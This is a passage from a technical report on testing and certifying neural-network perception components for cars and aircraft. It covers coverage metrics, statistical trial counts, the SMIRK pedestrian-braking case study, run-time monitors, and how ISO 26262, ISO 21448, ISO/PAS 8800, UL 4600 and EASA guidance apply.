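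Equal coverage of the cells is much better at finding the fog fault but much worse at finding the city fault, which causes ten times as many failures on the road. Zhao and colleagues cite an IBM study in which more than 60% of software faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A method that mainly finds such faults can lead to many corrections but barely improve safety. However, finding a rare fault can improve safety substantially if the resulting failure is deadly, which the model doesn't capture because it counts failures without weighing their harm.

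The model also assumes that developers completely remove each fault they find and introduce no new ones. That is optimistic for a network, because retraining on foggy images can change its outputs on sunny ones. Testers would need to repeat the tests in the other cells after each correction.

Zhao and colleagues also stress that the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage. To estimate it, engineers need the failure rate in each cell and the share of real driving that falls in that cell. Multiplying the two for each cell and adding the results gives the overall failure rate. Full coverage guarantees some data in every cell, but the shares have to come from the specified operating distribution, which engineers also need to check representativeness.

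Newer work also distinguishes coverage from the ability to find faults. In *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), simulated road users that acted at random achieved high situation coverage simply because they behaved differently in every run. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), which concerns coverage of a network's internal units, notes that a test set of only edge cases may find many faults while covering little.

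*M$^3$-Test* therefore judges a reduced set of tests by the failures it exposes. It counts only the questions that the model answers correctly in their original form but gets wrong once the picture or the wording changes. Stop-sign engineers could do the same by taking images in which the detector finds the sign, adding fog or rain, and recording the new misses in each cell. They could then use coverage to see which cells they have tested and the misses to decide which cells need more images.

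## Testing the trained model, and what the tests can show

A network trained on data that pass every check can still miss people, so engineers also have to examine the trained model. They can't verify it like a conventional program, because no specification defines the correct output for every image and nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading its parameters. Solvers can prove that a network meets some partial specifications, mostly for small networks or for small regions around known images. For the rest, engineers run the model on labelled images and count the errors to estimate how often it fails on similar images.

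### Known failures

ISO 26262, as Salay and Czarnecki read it, treats every failure in a software unit test as serious, because a programmer can fix any error that appears on a known input.

Removing a fault from a neural network is less certain than removing one from conventional software. Developers can add an image the network got wrong to the training set and retrain, but the network uses the same parameters for every image, so a change that corrects one output may make others wrong.

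Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that developers instead use testing to reduce the error rate to the level that the safety requirement and its ASIL allow, and use the surrounding architecture to deal with errors they can't remove. They also propose that engineers analyse why each test passed or failed. For example, a pedestrian detector might pass tests at crossings because it has learned to respond to the stripes on the road, and it would then miss the same people elsewhere.

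### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that the failure rate is below p with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that a component with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

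The 3 is −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, rounded up. The same rule works for a failure rate per hour, with hours of operation in place of trials.

| Claim | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The network misses fewer than 10% of images of runway signs | 29 images |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 |
| Fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation | about 15,000 operations |
| Failure rate below 10⁻⁴ | about 30,000 |
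| Failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour | 3 × 10⁸ hours |

The last row is the system requirement from the lane-centring case. A thousand cars driving day and night would need about 34 years to accumulate the 300 million hours.

The first and third rows both come from Pai's runway-sign example. He derived the model requirement from the component requirement. Testing the component requirement takes hundreds of times as many trials as testing the model requirement, and each of those trials is a whole taxi operation. Testing only the model requirement would be much easier, but it would not reveal clustered misses.

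If failures occur, the tester needs more trials. Supporting a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures and 473 with one. The tester also has to set the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get a favourable run by luck.

Choosing among several models causes a similar problem. If a team trains 20 models that each fail 1% of the time, and tests each on 299 new images, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures. The count of trials must also restart from zero after retraining, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

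### Why video frames are not independent trials

A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but they provide far less evidence than 30,000 independent trials because misses cluster, as they did for lane markings. Even at 112 km/h, a car moves only about a metre between frames, so consecutive images are nearly the same.

Survey statisticians use a simple formula for samples that come in groups. If n frames come from sequences of m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same sequence, the data are worth about

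n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

independent frames. SMIRK, the simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, shows how much this matters. The verification data of Borg and colleagues contain 202,712 images of pedestrians, which come from 1,848 simulated scenarios of about 110 frames each.

| Correlation between errors in a scenario | Equivalent number of independent frames |
|---|---|
| 0 | 202,712 |
| 0.1 | about 17,000 |
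| 0.5 | about 3,700 |
| 1 | 1,848 |

Borg and colleagues' results show that errors cluster, though the paper does not report the correlation. Within 80 m, the network missed 210 of about 152,000 pedestrian images. If those misses had been independent, about three of the five-frame sequences would have contained two or more, but 201 did.

Even the scenarios are not independent, because the same three human figures appear in all of them. If a network succeeds on three randomly chosen people, the formula for failure-free trials supports only the claim that it fails on fewer than 63% of people.

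### Measuring how much of a network the tests exercise

Because any practical amount of testing can miss rare failures, developers of ordinary software also measure structural coverage, the share of the program's internal parts that the tests exercise. ISO 26262 requires this measurement, both to judge whether the tests are complete and to show that the program contains no unintended functions. Its strictest measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition independently affects the decision. If a program brakes when an obstacle is close and the car is moving, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

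An engineer who finds an untested branch can read the code, identify the requirement it implements and write a test, or delete the branch if it implements no requirement.

DeepXplore, a 2017 tool for generating test images, introduced a counterpart for networks called neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the network's simple computing units, and it counts as covered if at least one test input raises its output above a threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, illustrate the measure, which can be written as

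NC = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

where N is the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs and t the threshold. The output out(n, x) is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within each layer. (Their printed formula has "for all x", which would count only neurons that every input activates.) In their example with six neurons, coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

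*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) adapts MC/DC by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Sign-sign coverage, one of the paper's four versions, requires two test inputs for each pair of condition and decision neurons. Between the two inputs, the condition neuron switches on or off, the other neurons in its layer keep their state, and the decision neuron also switches.

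An earlier paper, *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), proves that this criterion is stricter than neuron coverage. It also takes a lot of computation, because two adjacent, fully connected layers with 1,000 neurons each form a million pairs.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that the original MC/DC can give any assurance for networks, because full coverage is either trivial or intractable. A network that uses the smooth function tanh has no branches, so a single test covers it. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, every neuron is a branch, so each added neuron doubles the number of possible branch combinations. They add that developers can't assign a meaning to an individual neuron in advance, so they can't trace an uncovered neuron back to a requirement as they can with an uncovered branch.

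### Whether higher structural coverage finds more faults

High neuron coverage can be very easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%, and reports that faulty behaviour can still appear after that.

Finer criteria have a different problem, because errors found using them are weak evidence that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) describes a preliminary study in which adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a network fail) turned up throughout the finely divided space of neuron states, while natural images were sparse there. A search designed to cause errors could therefore succeed almost anywhere in that space.

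Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption on a larger scale. They modified two standard algorithms for creating adversarial examples by adding a term that rewards activating more neurons. Using different settings, they generated 2,095 test suites containing over 200,000 images for eight networks that recognise digits, classify small photographs or predict steering angles. They calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and each of three desirable properties of a test suite.

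| Property | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The images make the network fail | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| The images look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| The network's answers are spread evenly over the possible outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

These results undermine the idea that raising neuron coverage improves a test suite. They are weaker evidence that raising it makes a suite worse, because the algorithm optimized for coverage and failures at the same time, and the two objectives may have conflicted. Every fault in the study was a successful adversarial attack, and none of the networks was an object detector.

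The loss of naturalness matters for safety standards. Salay and Czarnecki would let developers add tests to raise structural coverage only if those tests meet the data requirements. An image that could never come from the car's camera would not qualify, even if it activated a neuron that other tests rarely activate.

Other studies reached similar conclusions:

- Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided generation of test images with methods that follow the network's gradients, which show how to change an image to increase the error. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, summarise the outcome: the coverage-guided method was less effective.
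- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a small experiment on sign-sign coverage with 200 test sets of 1,000 images. Sets with higher coverage tended to contain a smaller share of adversarial images (a correlation of −0.54).
- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concludes that coverage is not a good indicator.

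Defenders of structural coverage responded with new measures. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, focus on the neurons that matter most to the network's results. *NPC* (2022) accepts that studies had found no correlation between structural coverage and defect detection, and instead measures coverage of a decision structure extracted from the network.

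*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, gives the main argument for continuing to use them. Errors on unfamiliar inputs are more likely to involve neuron states that familiar inputs rarely produce, so testers should target those states. This is a good reason to examine inputs that produce rare states, but not to treat the percentage of covered neurons as a measure of safety.

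A 2023 measure called NLC uses no thresholds and scores how widely the neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* uses one neuron to show that adding valid tests can lower the score. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

NLC's developers suggested ignoring tests that don't raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the two smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments, the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

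*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends work on these criteria to language models. Developers of perception components can use structural coverage to look for unusual inputs, but they have no good evidence that a high score means adequate testing.

### SMIRK, a complete worked example

The published test strategy for SMIRK does not rely on neuron coverage. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS and published the requirements, data, software and all 34 documents the method prescribes, so outsiders can check the results.

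SMIRK assists a driver on country roads at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. It brakes only after a series of checks:

1. A radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A trained network finds a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. A second network, the anomaly detector, finds that the contents of the detector's box resemble the training data.
4. Simple rules confirm that the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.

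Each of the simulator's eight human figures appears in 616 scenarios, with different speeds, directions and distances. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road, to test whether the car brakes for things that are not people. One company led the network's training, and engineers from another tested it on the verification data.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns to reconstruct images like those in its training data well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object. The table shows the results on the verification data with and without the detector.

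| Requirement | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detects at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% (fails) | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-frame sequences have two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% (fails) |

The percentages in the first row understate recall because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The network found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contained one, and in 98.0% when used with the anomaly detector. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, within the limit of 50 cm.

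The verdict in the last row differs from the published one. The written requirement must hold for 99% of sequences, so at most 1% may fail, but the test report uses a limit of 3% and records a pass. Under the written requirement, neither version of the component meets all four limits on the verification data.

### What the subgroups show

Borg and colleagues also report results for separate groups of images. The verification data contain one woman, one child and one man, who is a construction worker.

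| Group, at all distances | Missed by the network alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Man (construction worker) | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Woman | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Child | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Anyone touching the edge of the image | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 m away, beyond the range the requirements cover. Within 80 m, the complete component found the child in 99.4% of images.

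The construction worker is a more serious case. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 m of the car, and 92% of them involved him. The three figures in the training data wear casual or business clothes, so his work clothes may have looked unfamiliar. The three verification figures appear in the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of his images should be within 50 m. His miss rate at that range would then be about 9%, which exceeds the 7% limit even though the average miss rate of 3.2% meets it.

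A car on a country road may well encounter a road worker. The requirements also state that the component must identify pedestrians regardless of appearance, but they set no separate limit for each group.

A rule in the software can make such errors worse. Once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, whatever later frames show. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a wrong rejection, a pedestrian in view for three seconds (30 frames) would have a 26% chance of being wrongly rejected at some point and ignored from then on.

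Based on its hazard analysis, the team accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. A driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do almost nothing if SMIRK brakes for no reason. This reasoning assumes an attentive driver, so it would not apply to a driverless car.

### From images to the whole car

The team also drove the complete simulated car through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a basic shape, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, and it never braked for a shape. It still hit the pedestrian twice. In one case, a person 20 m away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and had hardly slowed when it hit them. The perception component met its requirement, but that was not enough to prevent the collision.

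Borg and colleagues chose the 25 scenarios by pairwise testing and state that they cover all pairs of conditions. However, six figures and five walking directions form 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios can't cover them all. Only one figure walks straight towards the car, although a child could too.

The number of test scenarios is also small. If the scenarios had been random and independent, 25 successes would support a failure rate below about 11%, and 13 successes with shapes would support a rate below about 21%. The shapes are a limited test, since a team that simulates its data has to think of every object the network might mistake for a person. Borg and colleagues call this an open problem.

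The SMIRK team concludes that it has provided sufficient evidence that the trained component is safe within its ODD, and stresses that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The team's figures support a weaker conclusion, because of the problems with the sequence requirement and the construction worker. Both problems are visible because the team published its requirements and its results by subgroup.

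### Redundancy and conventional safety channels

When a component can't reach the necessary failure rate, engineers can combine it with others, but the effect depends on how they combine them. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians, independently. If the car brakes when either reports a pedestrian, it misses only 0.01% of them, but it brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both report one, false alarms become rarer, but it misses 1.99% of pedestrians. SMIRK works the second way, because every check has to succeed before the car brakes.

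The 0.01% figure also depends on the two detectors' misses being independent. If one miss in ten has a cause that affects both detectors, such as fog, the car misses about 0.11%, eleven times as many. Salay and Czarnecki recommend varying the type of model and the training data. But in their own example of an ensemble, the models that vote are all trained on the same data, so a gap in that data could affect every vote.

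Redundancy can reduce the 300 million hours of testing, but only if the team has evidence beyond the driving tests that the channels fail independently, such as their use of different physical sensors. Two independent channels that each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour would both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and each channel needs only about 30,000 hours of failure-free tests. Those tests don't measure how often the channels fail together, and demonstrating the combined rate by driving would again take 300 million hours.

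A conventional safety channel, such as the programmed obstacle detector in the safety envelope described earlier, is therefore more convincing than a second network, but engineers still have to test its sensor.

Salay and Czarnecki describe two other arrangements that use a partial specification:

- In a gated architecture, a program first applies the rules that developers could write down. The trained model handles only the inputs that those rules don't settle.
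- In a simplex architecture, a cautious fallback, such as the 8-foot rule mentioned earlier, takes over when the model's confidence is low.

The second arrangement works only if the model's confidence falls when it is wrong, but Dario and colleagues note that deep networks are often overconfident in their mistakes.

### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks the component during operation and rejects outputs when there is reason to distrust them. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor and apply them to runway detection.

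| Monitor | What it checks | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether the stated conditions hold, such as the aircraft's position in the landing cone | Errors under permitted conditions |
| Out-of-distribution | Whether the input resembles the training data | Errors on familiar-looking inputs |
| Out-of-model-scope | Whether this particular model is likely to be wrong, for example because a detected object suddenly disappears | Errors that leave no trace in the model's internal states or outputs |

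The second and third kinds often use the same techniques but have different aims. As Dario and colleagues explain, a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. SMIRK's pedestrian network found an unfamiliar figure, the construction worker, in 99.9% of images, but the anomaly detector rejected many of those correct detections. A monitor should therefore be judged by how many of the model's errors it catches and how many correct outputs it rejects, rather than by how well it recognises unfamiliar images.

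SMIRK's anomaly detector runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can prevent unnecessary braking but can't recover a missed person. Its designers first gave it the whole image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but did not detect basic shapes. They then restricted it to the contents of the bounding box around the reported pedestrian, which made it better at rejecting shapes but less suited to noticing that the car has left its ODD. They also switched it off for objects closer than 10 m, where its results were unreliable.

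Even a good monitor needs a low rate of false alarms and a safe response when it rejects a frame. At ten frames per second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of frames raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. SMIRK responds to a rejection by leaving the driver in control. A driverless car would have to slow down or stop, which can be dangerous if it happens often.

### Following a failed test back up the levels

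A failed test does not show which level of specification is at fault. Salay and Czarnecki list questions for finding out, starting with whether the function needs a trained model at all. The table applies their approach to the missed construction worker.

| Level | Question | Possible repair for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Component safety requirement | Would a programmed function be enough? | Brake for every large object that the radar finds on a collision course, and accept braking for cones |
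| Model requirement | Does the score hide the failure? | Apply the 7% limit to each type of pedestrian separately |
| Partial behavioural specification | Does someone know a rule that the output broke? | Require that a change of clothes not turn an accepted pedestrian into an anomaly |
| Data requirements | Which images would have prevented the failure? | Require work clothes in the training data, not just in the whole collection |
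| Dataset | How can the team obtain those images? | Recolour the clothes of existing figures, or add new figures to the simulator |
| Trained model | Would different training or settings help? | Retrain the anomaly detector or raise its threshold, and check how many shapes then get through |
| Architecture | Can another part of the system tolerate the error? | Let later frames overturn a rejection |

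Several of these repairs may be necessary. New training images might correct the error for this worker. But without a separate limit for each group, the next version could fail on a dismounted cyclist or a person in a raincoat, and the average would again hide the failure.

Engineers can also change the requirement, as the SMIRK team in effect did when it tested against 3% instead of 1%. The change is justified only if a new calculation, starting from the hazard, shows that the car can tolerate more sequences with repeated misses.

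After a repair, the team needs to repeat the earlier tests and also collect new verification data. Once developers have used the construction worker's images to find and fix a fault, good results on those images no longer show how the component performs on someone new. The simulator's catalogue has only one construction worker, so the team would have to create another.

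## Judging each level against the standards

An assessor must compare a team's requirements, data and test results with the wording of particular standards. At each of the six levels, this evidence may meet a rule as written, meet it only if someone adapts the rule to trained components while keeping its purpose, or fail to serve that purpose however the rule is worded.

### What applies in December 2026

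| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, Part 6 | Faults in road-vehicle software | Second edition 2018, replacing that of 2011 |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from performance limits, without any fault | Full standard since 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision | Third edition 2023 |
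| EASA concept paper | Machine learning in aviation | Issue 02 published in 2024; Issue 03 proposed |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed European specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Under consideration |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development of aviation systems that use machine learning | Draft |

ISO and UL revise their documents, so an assessor should check their catalogues for a newer edition before citing a clause. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a provisional document that ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

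The aviation documents are less settled. ED-324 is a joint project of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International, which calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's status page, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a technical meeting, gave an earlier target of June 2026. The committee's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in June 2027.

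The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued its guidance as concept papers. Issue 02 (March 2024) covers AI that assists people or works with them. Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. Issue 02 remains the reference for a detector trained on labelled images.

EASA is also writing rules, and its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded by September. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

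### ISO 26262 and the 2018 adaptation

Salay and Czarnecki proposed the detailed compliance rules for ISO 26262 after going through every software requirement in Part 6 and rewriting those that do not fit a trained component. The rules are not part of the standard, so a team can't claim conformity by following all of them. They use the clause numbers of the 2011 edition, some of which no longer match because the 2018 edition moved code reviews into the same clause as unit tests.

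| Proposed rule | What it requires | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4.1ML | The strongest partial behavioural specification of each software safety requirement, and a specification of the dataset | Partial behavioural specification; data requirements |
| 6.4.8ML | Verification of both against the requirements above them, including adequate coverage of the input domain | Partial behavioural specification; data requirements |
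| MLDS1 | A dataset for training, validation and testing | Verified dataset |
| MLDS2 | Verification that the dataset meets the data requirements | Verified dataset |
| MLDS3 | Analysis and measurement of the uncertainty in the dataset | Verified dataset |
| 9.4.5ML | Measurement of structural coverage; if it is too low, a rationale or extra tests that meet the data requirements | Trained model |

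All of this assumes that the network is a component with its own function. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network has no separate pedestrian detector, so engineers have no component to which they can allocate the requirement to identify pedestrians. Any internal structure that resembles a detector may change when they retrain the network.

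Clause 6.4.1 applies only to functions whose failure could violate a technical safety requirement. In an example from Salay and Czarnecki, a detector outputs both bounding boxes and object classes, but only the boxes matter for safety, so the classification needs less rigour. An assessor should check this claim against the rest of the system, because the class also matters if the planner leaves more room for pedestrians than for bins.

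"Strongest" is difficult to verify because nobody can rule out a stronger constraint. An assessor can ask which constraints the team considered and rejected, and why.

The coverage rule in 6.4.8ML applies to the constraints and the data requirements together, since one may cover inputs that the other omits. This would allow a team to claim full coverage using a constraint that applies to every image but seldom determines the correct output, such as that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. An assessor should count a constraint as coverage only for inputs where it determines the output.

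MLDS3 distinguishes uncertainty inherent in the data, such as sensor noise, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, such as a difference between the training and test distributions. More images can reduce the second kind. Salay and Czarnecki divide the missing images further into "known unknowns", whose labels follow from existing examples, and "unknown unknowns", which are all the rest. A snowy copy of a labelled street scene is a known unknown. For unknown unknowns, they suggest arguing that nearly all safety-relevant cases belong to the other groups. That argument needs evidence from operation, because a dataset can't show how often things missing from it appear on the road.

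The adaptation works least well for the trained model. Clause 8.4.5 requires developers to show, through traceability, that each unit fulfils its safety requirements. Salay and Czarnecki kept this clause but acknowledged that meeting it depends heavily on progress in making networks interpretable. They also added a rule, MLFS1, that every feature the model uses must be causally related to its output. For instance, the model could not use an image's average brightness to detect a pedestrian, however well the two correlate in the data.

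A deep network learns its own features, so developers can't just list them. Salay and Czarnecki suggest tools such as LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. An expert can use these estimates to find faults, such as the network relying on the stripes of a crossing. But sensible explanations for many images don't establish that the network will use sensible features on the next one.

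Clause 9.4.5ML is easier to satisfy. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can yield 100% structural coverage. Coverage achieved that easily doesn't serve the clause's purpose.

According to the 2017 finding, roughly 14 of the 34 unit-level techniques (about 40%) do not apply to trained components. In the 2018 assessment, much of the inapplicable material consists of ten design principles for source code, including limits on pointers and a ban on recursion. Losing these principles matters less than one might expect from the percentage, because a network has no pointers to misuse.

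Salay and colleagues also found that the highly recommended techniques that carry over apply mostly at the lower ASILs, where less is at stake. They proposed that the standard define techniques by their intent. For example, the rule against reusing variable names exists to help people understand the code, so developers could replace it with any accepted method that makes a component easier to understand. The same reasoning supports the dataset rules, which restore something to check the component against, but not neuron coverage, which doesn't achieve the intent of the rule it replaces.

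### Road standards for performance limits and AI

ISO 21448 addresses perception more directly than ISO 26262 does. It treats an incomplete specification as a possible cause of harm, alongside limited performance. Engineers look for triggering conditions, circumstances that turn such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. Snow on a stop sign is a triggering condition if it causes the detector to miss the sign and the car to drive on.

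The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers must reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and argue that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough. The levels of specification help mainly with the known scenarios. For example, if snow on signs is a triggering condition, engineers can require that the data include snowy signs, require that the component's output stay the same when snow is added to an image, and set a separate recall threshold for snowy signs. For unknown scenarios, the evidence has to come from varied driving and from monitoring after release.

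The criterion in ISO 21448 is the residual risk of the vehicle's behaviour, so engineers can satisfy the standard without tracing a network's parameters. They still have to justify the detector's permitted error in terms of the vehicle's acceptable risk.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers more of the levels between the vehicle and the model. Engineers derive AI safety requirements from the surrounding system's safety requirements, and dataset requirements must trace to the AI safety requirements. The document treats the dataset as a product with its own life cycle, from requirements and design through verification and validation to maintenance.

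An assessor should follow the dataset links in both directions. In the British stop-sign example, each data requirement has a plausible parent, so an assessor who started from the data requirements would find no fault. The assessor would have to start from the safety requirement to see that no data requirement covers distance.

UL 4600 requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address, including machine learning and the data it relies on, but it sets no minimum recall or maximum crash rate. The developer proposes and defends the criteria, and an independent assessor judges the argument. The standard is for vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it would not cover SMIRK, which assists an attentive driver.

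### EASA's learning-assurance objectives

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that it may be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. It responds with learning assurance, a planned set of activities meant to find and correct errors in the learning process. These activities follow a W-shaped process, which joins a V for data and training to the usual V for system development.

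Each objective has a code. Stefani and colleagues and Bezzecchi and colleagues between them describe the ones that concern data and models:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | State quality requirements for training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and the traceability of their origin |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness |
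| LM-02, LM-05 | Define suitable performance metrics and check the model against them on independent data |
| LM-04 | Give quantifiable bounds on how well the model generalises |
| LM-06 | Show that converting the model for use in the aircraft doesn't degrade it |
| LM-16 | Show pairwise coverage of the ODD parameters |

The data objectives fit the levels of specification well, but they leave the applicant to choose the numerical values. EASA's suggested means of compliance for representativeness includes the chi-squared test, despite its problems with large datasets. It sets no threshold for an acceptable mismatch. Pairwise coverage under LM-16 can miss dangerous combinations of three conditions.

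LM-04 is stricter, and a calculation shows what it can deliver. If n test images are independent and come from the same distribution as those in operation, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most

exp(−2 n ε²)

At 95% confidence, the bound has a margin of error, ε, of 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 independent images. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points requires about 1.5 million. Applicants can produce a valid bound for a deep network, but it applies only to the distribution they tested and is far too loose to support a very low failure rate.

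Some objectives have weak means of compliance. Objective ET-04 says applicants should avoid unfair bias in datasets and trained models where it could harm safety, as it would if a detector missed wheelchair users more often than other people. In Issue 02, EASA anticipates that applicants will comply by raising awareness among everyone involved in development, for example through a policy or training material, but a team that is aware of bias could still ship such a detector. The separate guidance on learning assurance covers bias in training data, so an assessor should ask for recall by group under the performance objectives.

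EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities also proposes that an AI tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but needs it if a safety activity relies on the tool without that check. By this reasoning, the second detector that corrected runway corners for LARD 2.0 would need qualification unless someone checked its corrections.

### ED-324 and the American view

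Aviation assigns each function a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. According to the SAE International and EUROCAE slides, the first issue of ED-324 covers only level C and below, and only models that are trained on labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept applications with machine-learning items at level A or B.

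Under this restriction, a developer could use the standard for the runway-sign warning, which addressed a minor failure, corresponding to level D. A detector that guides a landing without an independent check could cause a crash if it misplaced the runway, so the standard would not cover it.

Within its limits, the draft accepts performance thresholds as the measure of safety. The slides also state that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These positions are compatible only if "correct" means the model meets its thresholds. A runway detector could then be correct and still miss one runway image in a hundred, which is very different from what "correct" usually means for software.

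Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a concern at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that ED-324 puts more emphasis on the development process than on the deployed product. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements about six characteristics of the model and then show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs agree with the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its ODD
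- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in that estimate
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Most of these correspond to levels already described. Expected error and confidence belong to the model requirement, sensitivity is close to an invariant, and the last item concerns the dataset. The definition of behaviour is less helpful because it classes every output within the ODD as intended and only outputs outside it as unintended. A missed pedestrian in clear daylight would therefore count as intended behaviour with an error.

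The FAA has agreed on a method of compliance for one neural network, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. (Cofer, one of the three authors, works at Collins.) The function is level D, and the pilot makes the decision. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which can supply the right answer for any input. The agreement shows that a regulator can accept a learned component under existing processes, but it offers little help with perception, where no such algorithm exists.

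### The verdicts

In the tables below, "as written" means suitable evidence at that level can satisfy the document without changing its rules. "Adapted" means someone has to change or extend a rule. Where a cell for ISO 26262 names one of the 2018 proposals, the verdict assumes that proposal.

| Level | ISO 26262, Part 6 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component safety requirement | As written: engineers can trace it to a technical safety requirement | As written: it can take a share of the acceptable risk for the vehicle | As written: it is an AI safety requirement | As written: the safety case can link it to a hazard |
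| Model requirement | Adapted: the software rules have no place for a tolerated error rate | As written: engineers may verify sensing performance separately, if they justify the threshold | As written: it makes an AI safety requirement measurable | As written: the team sets and defends the threshold |
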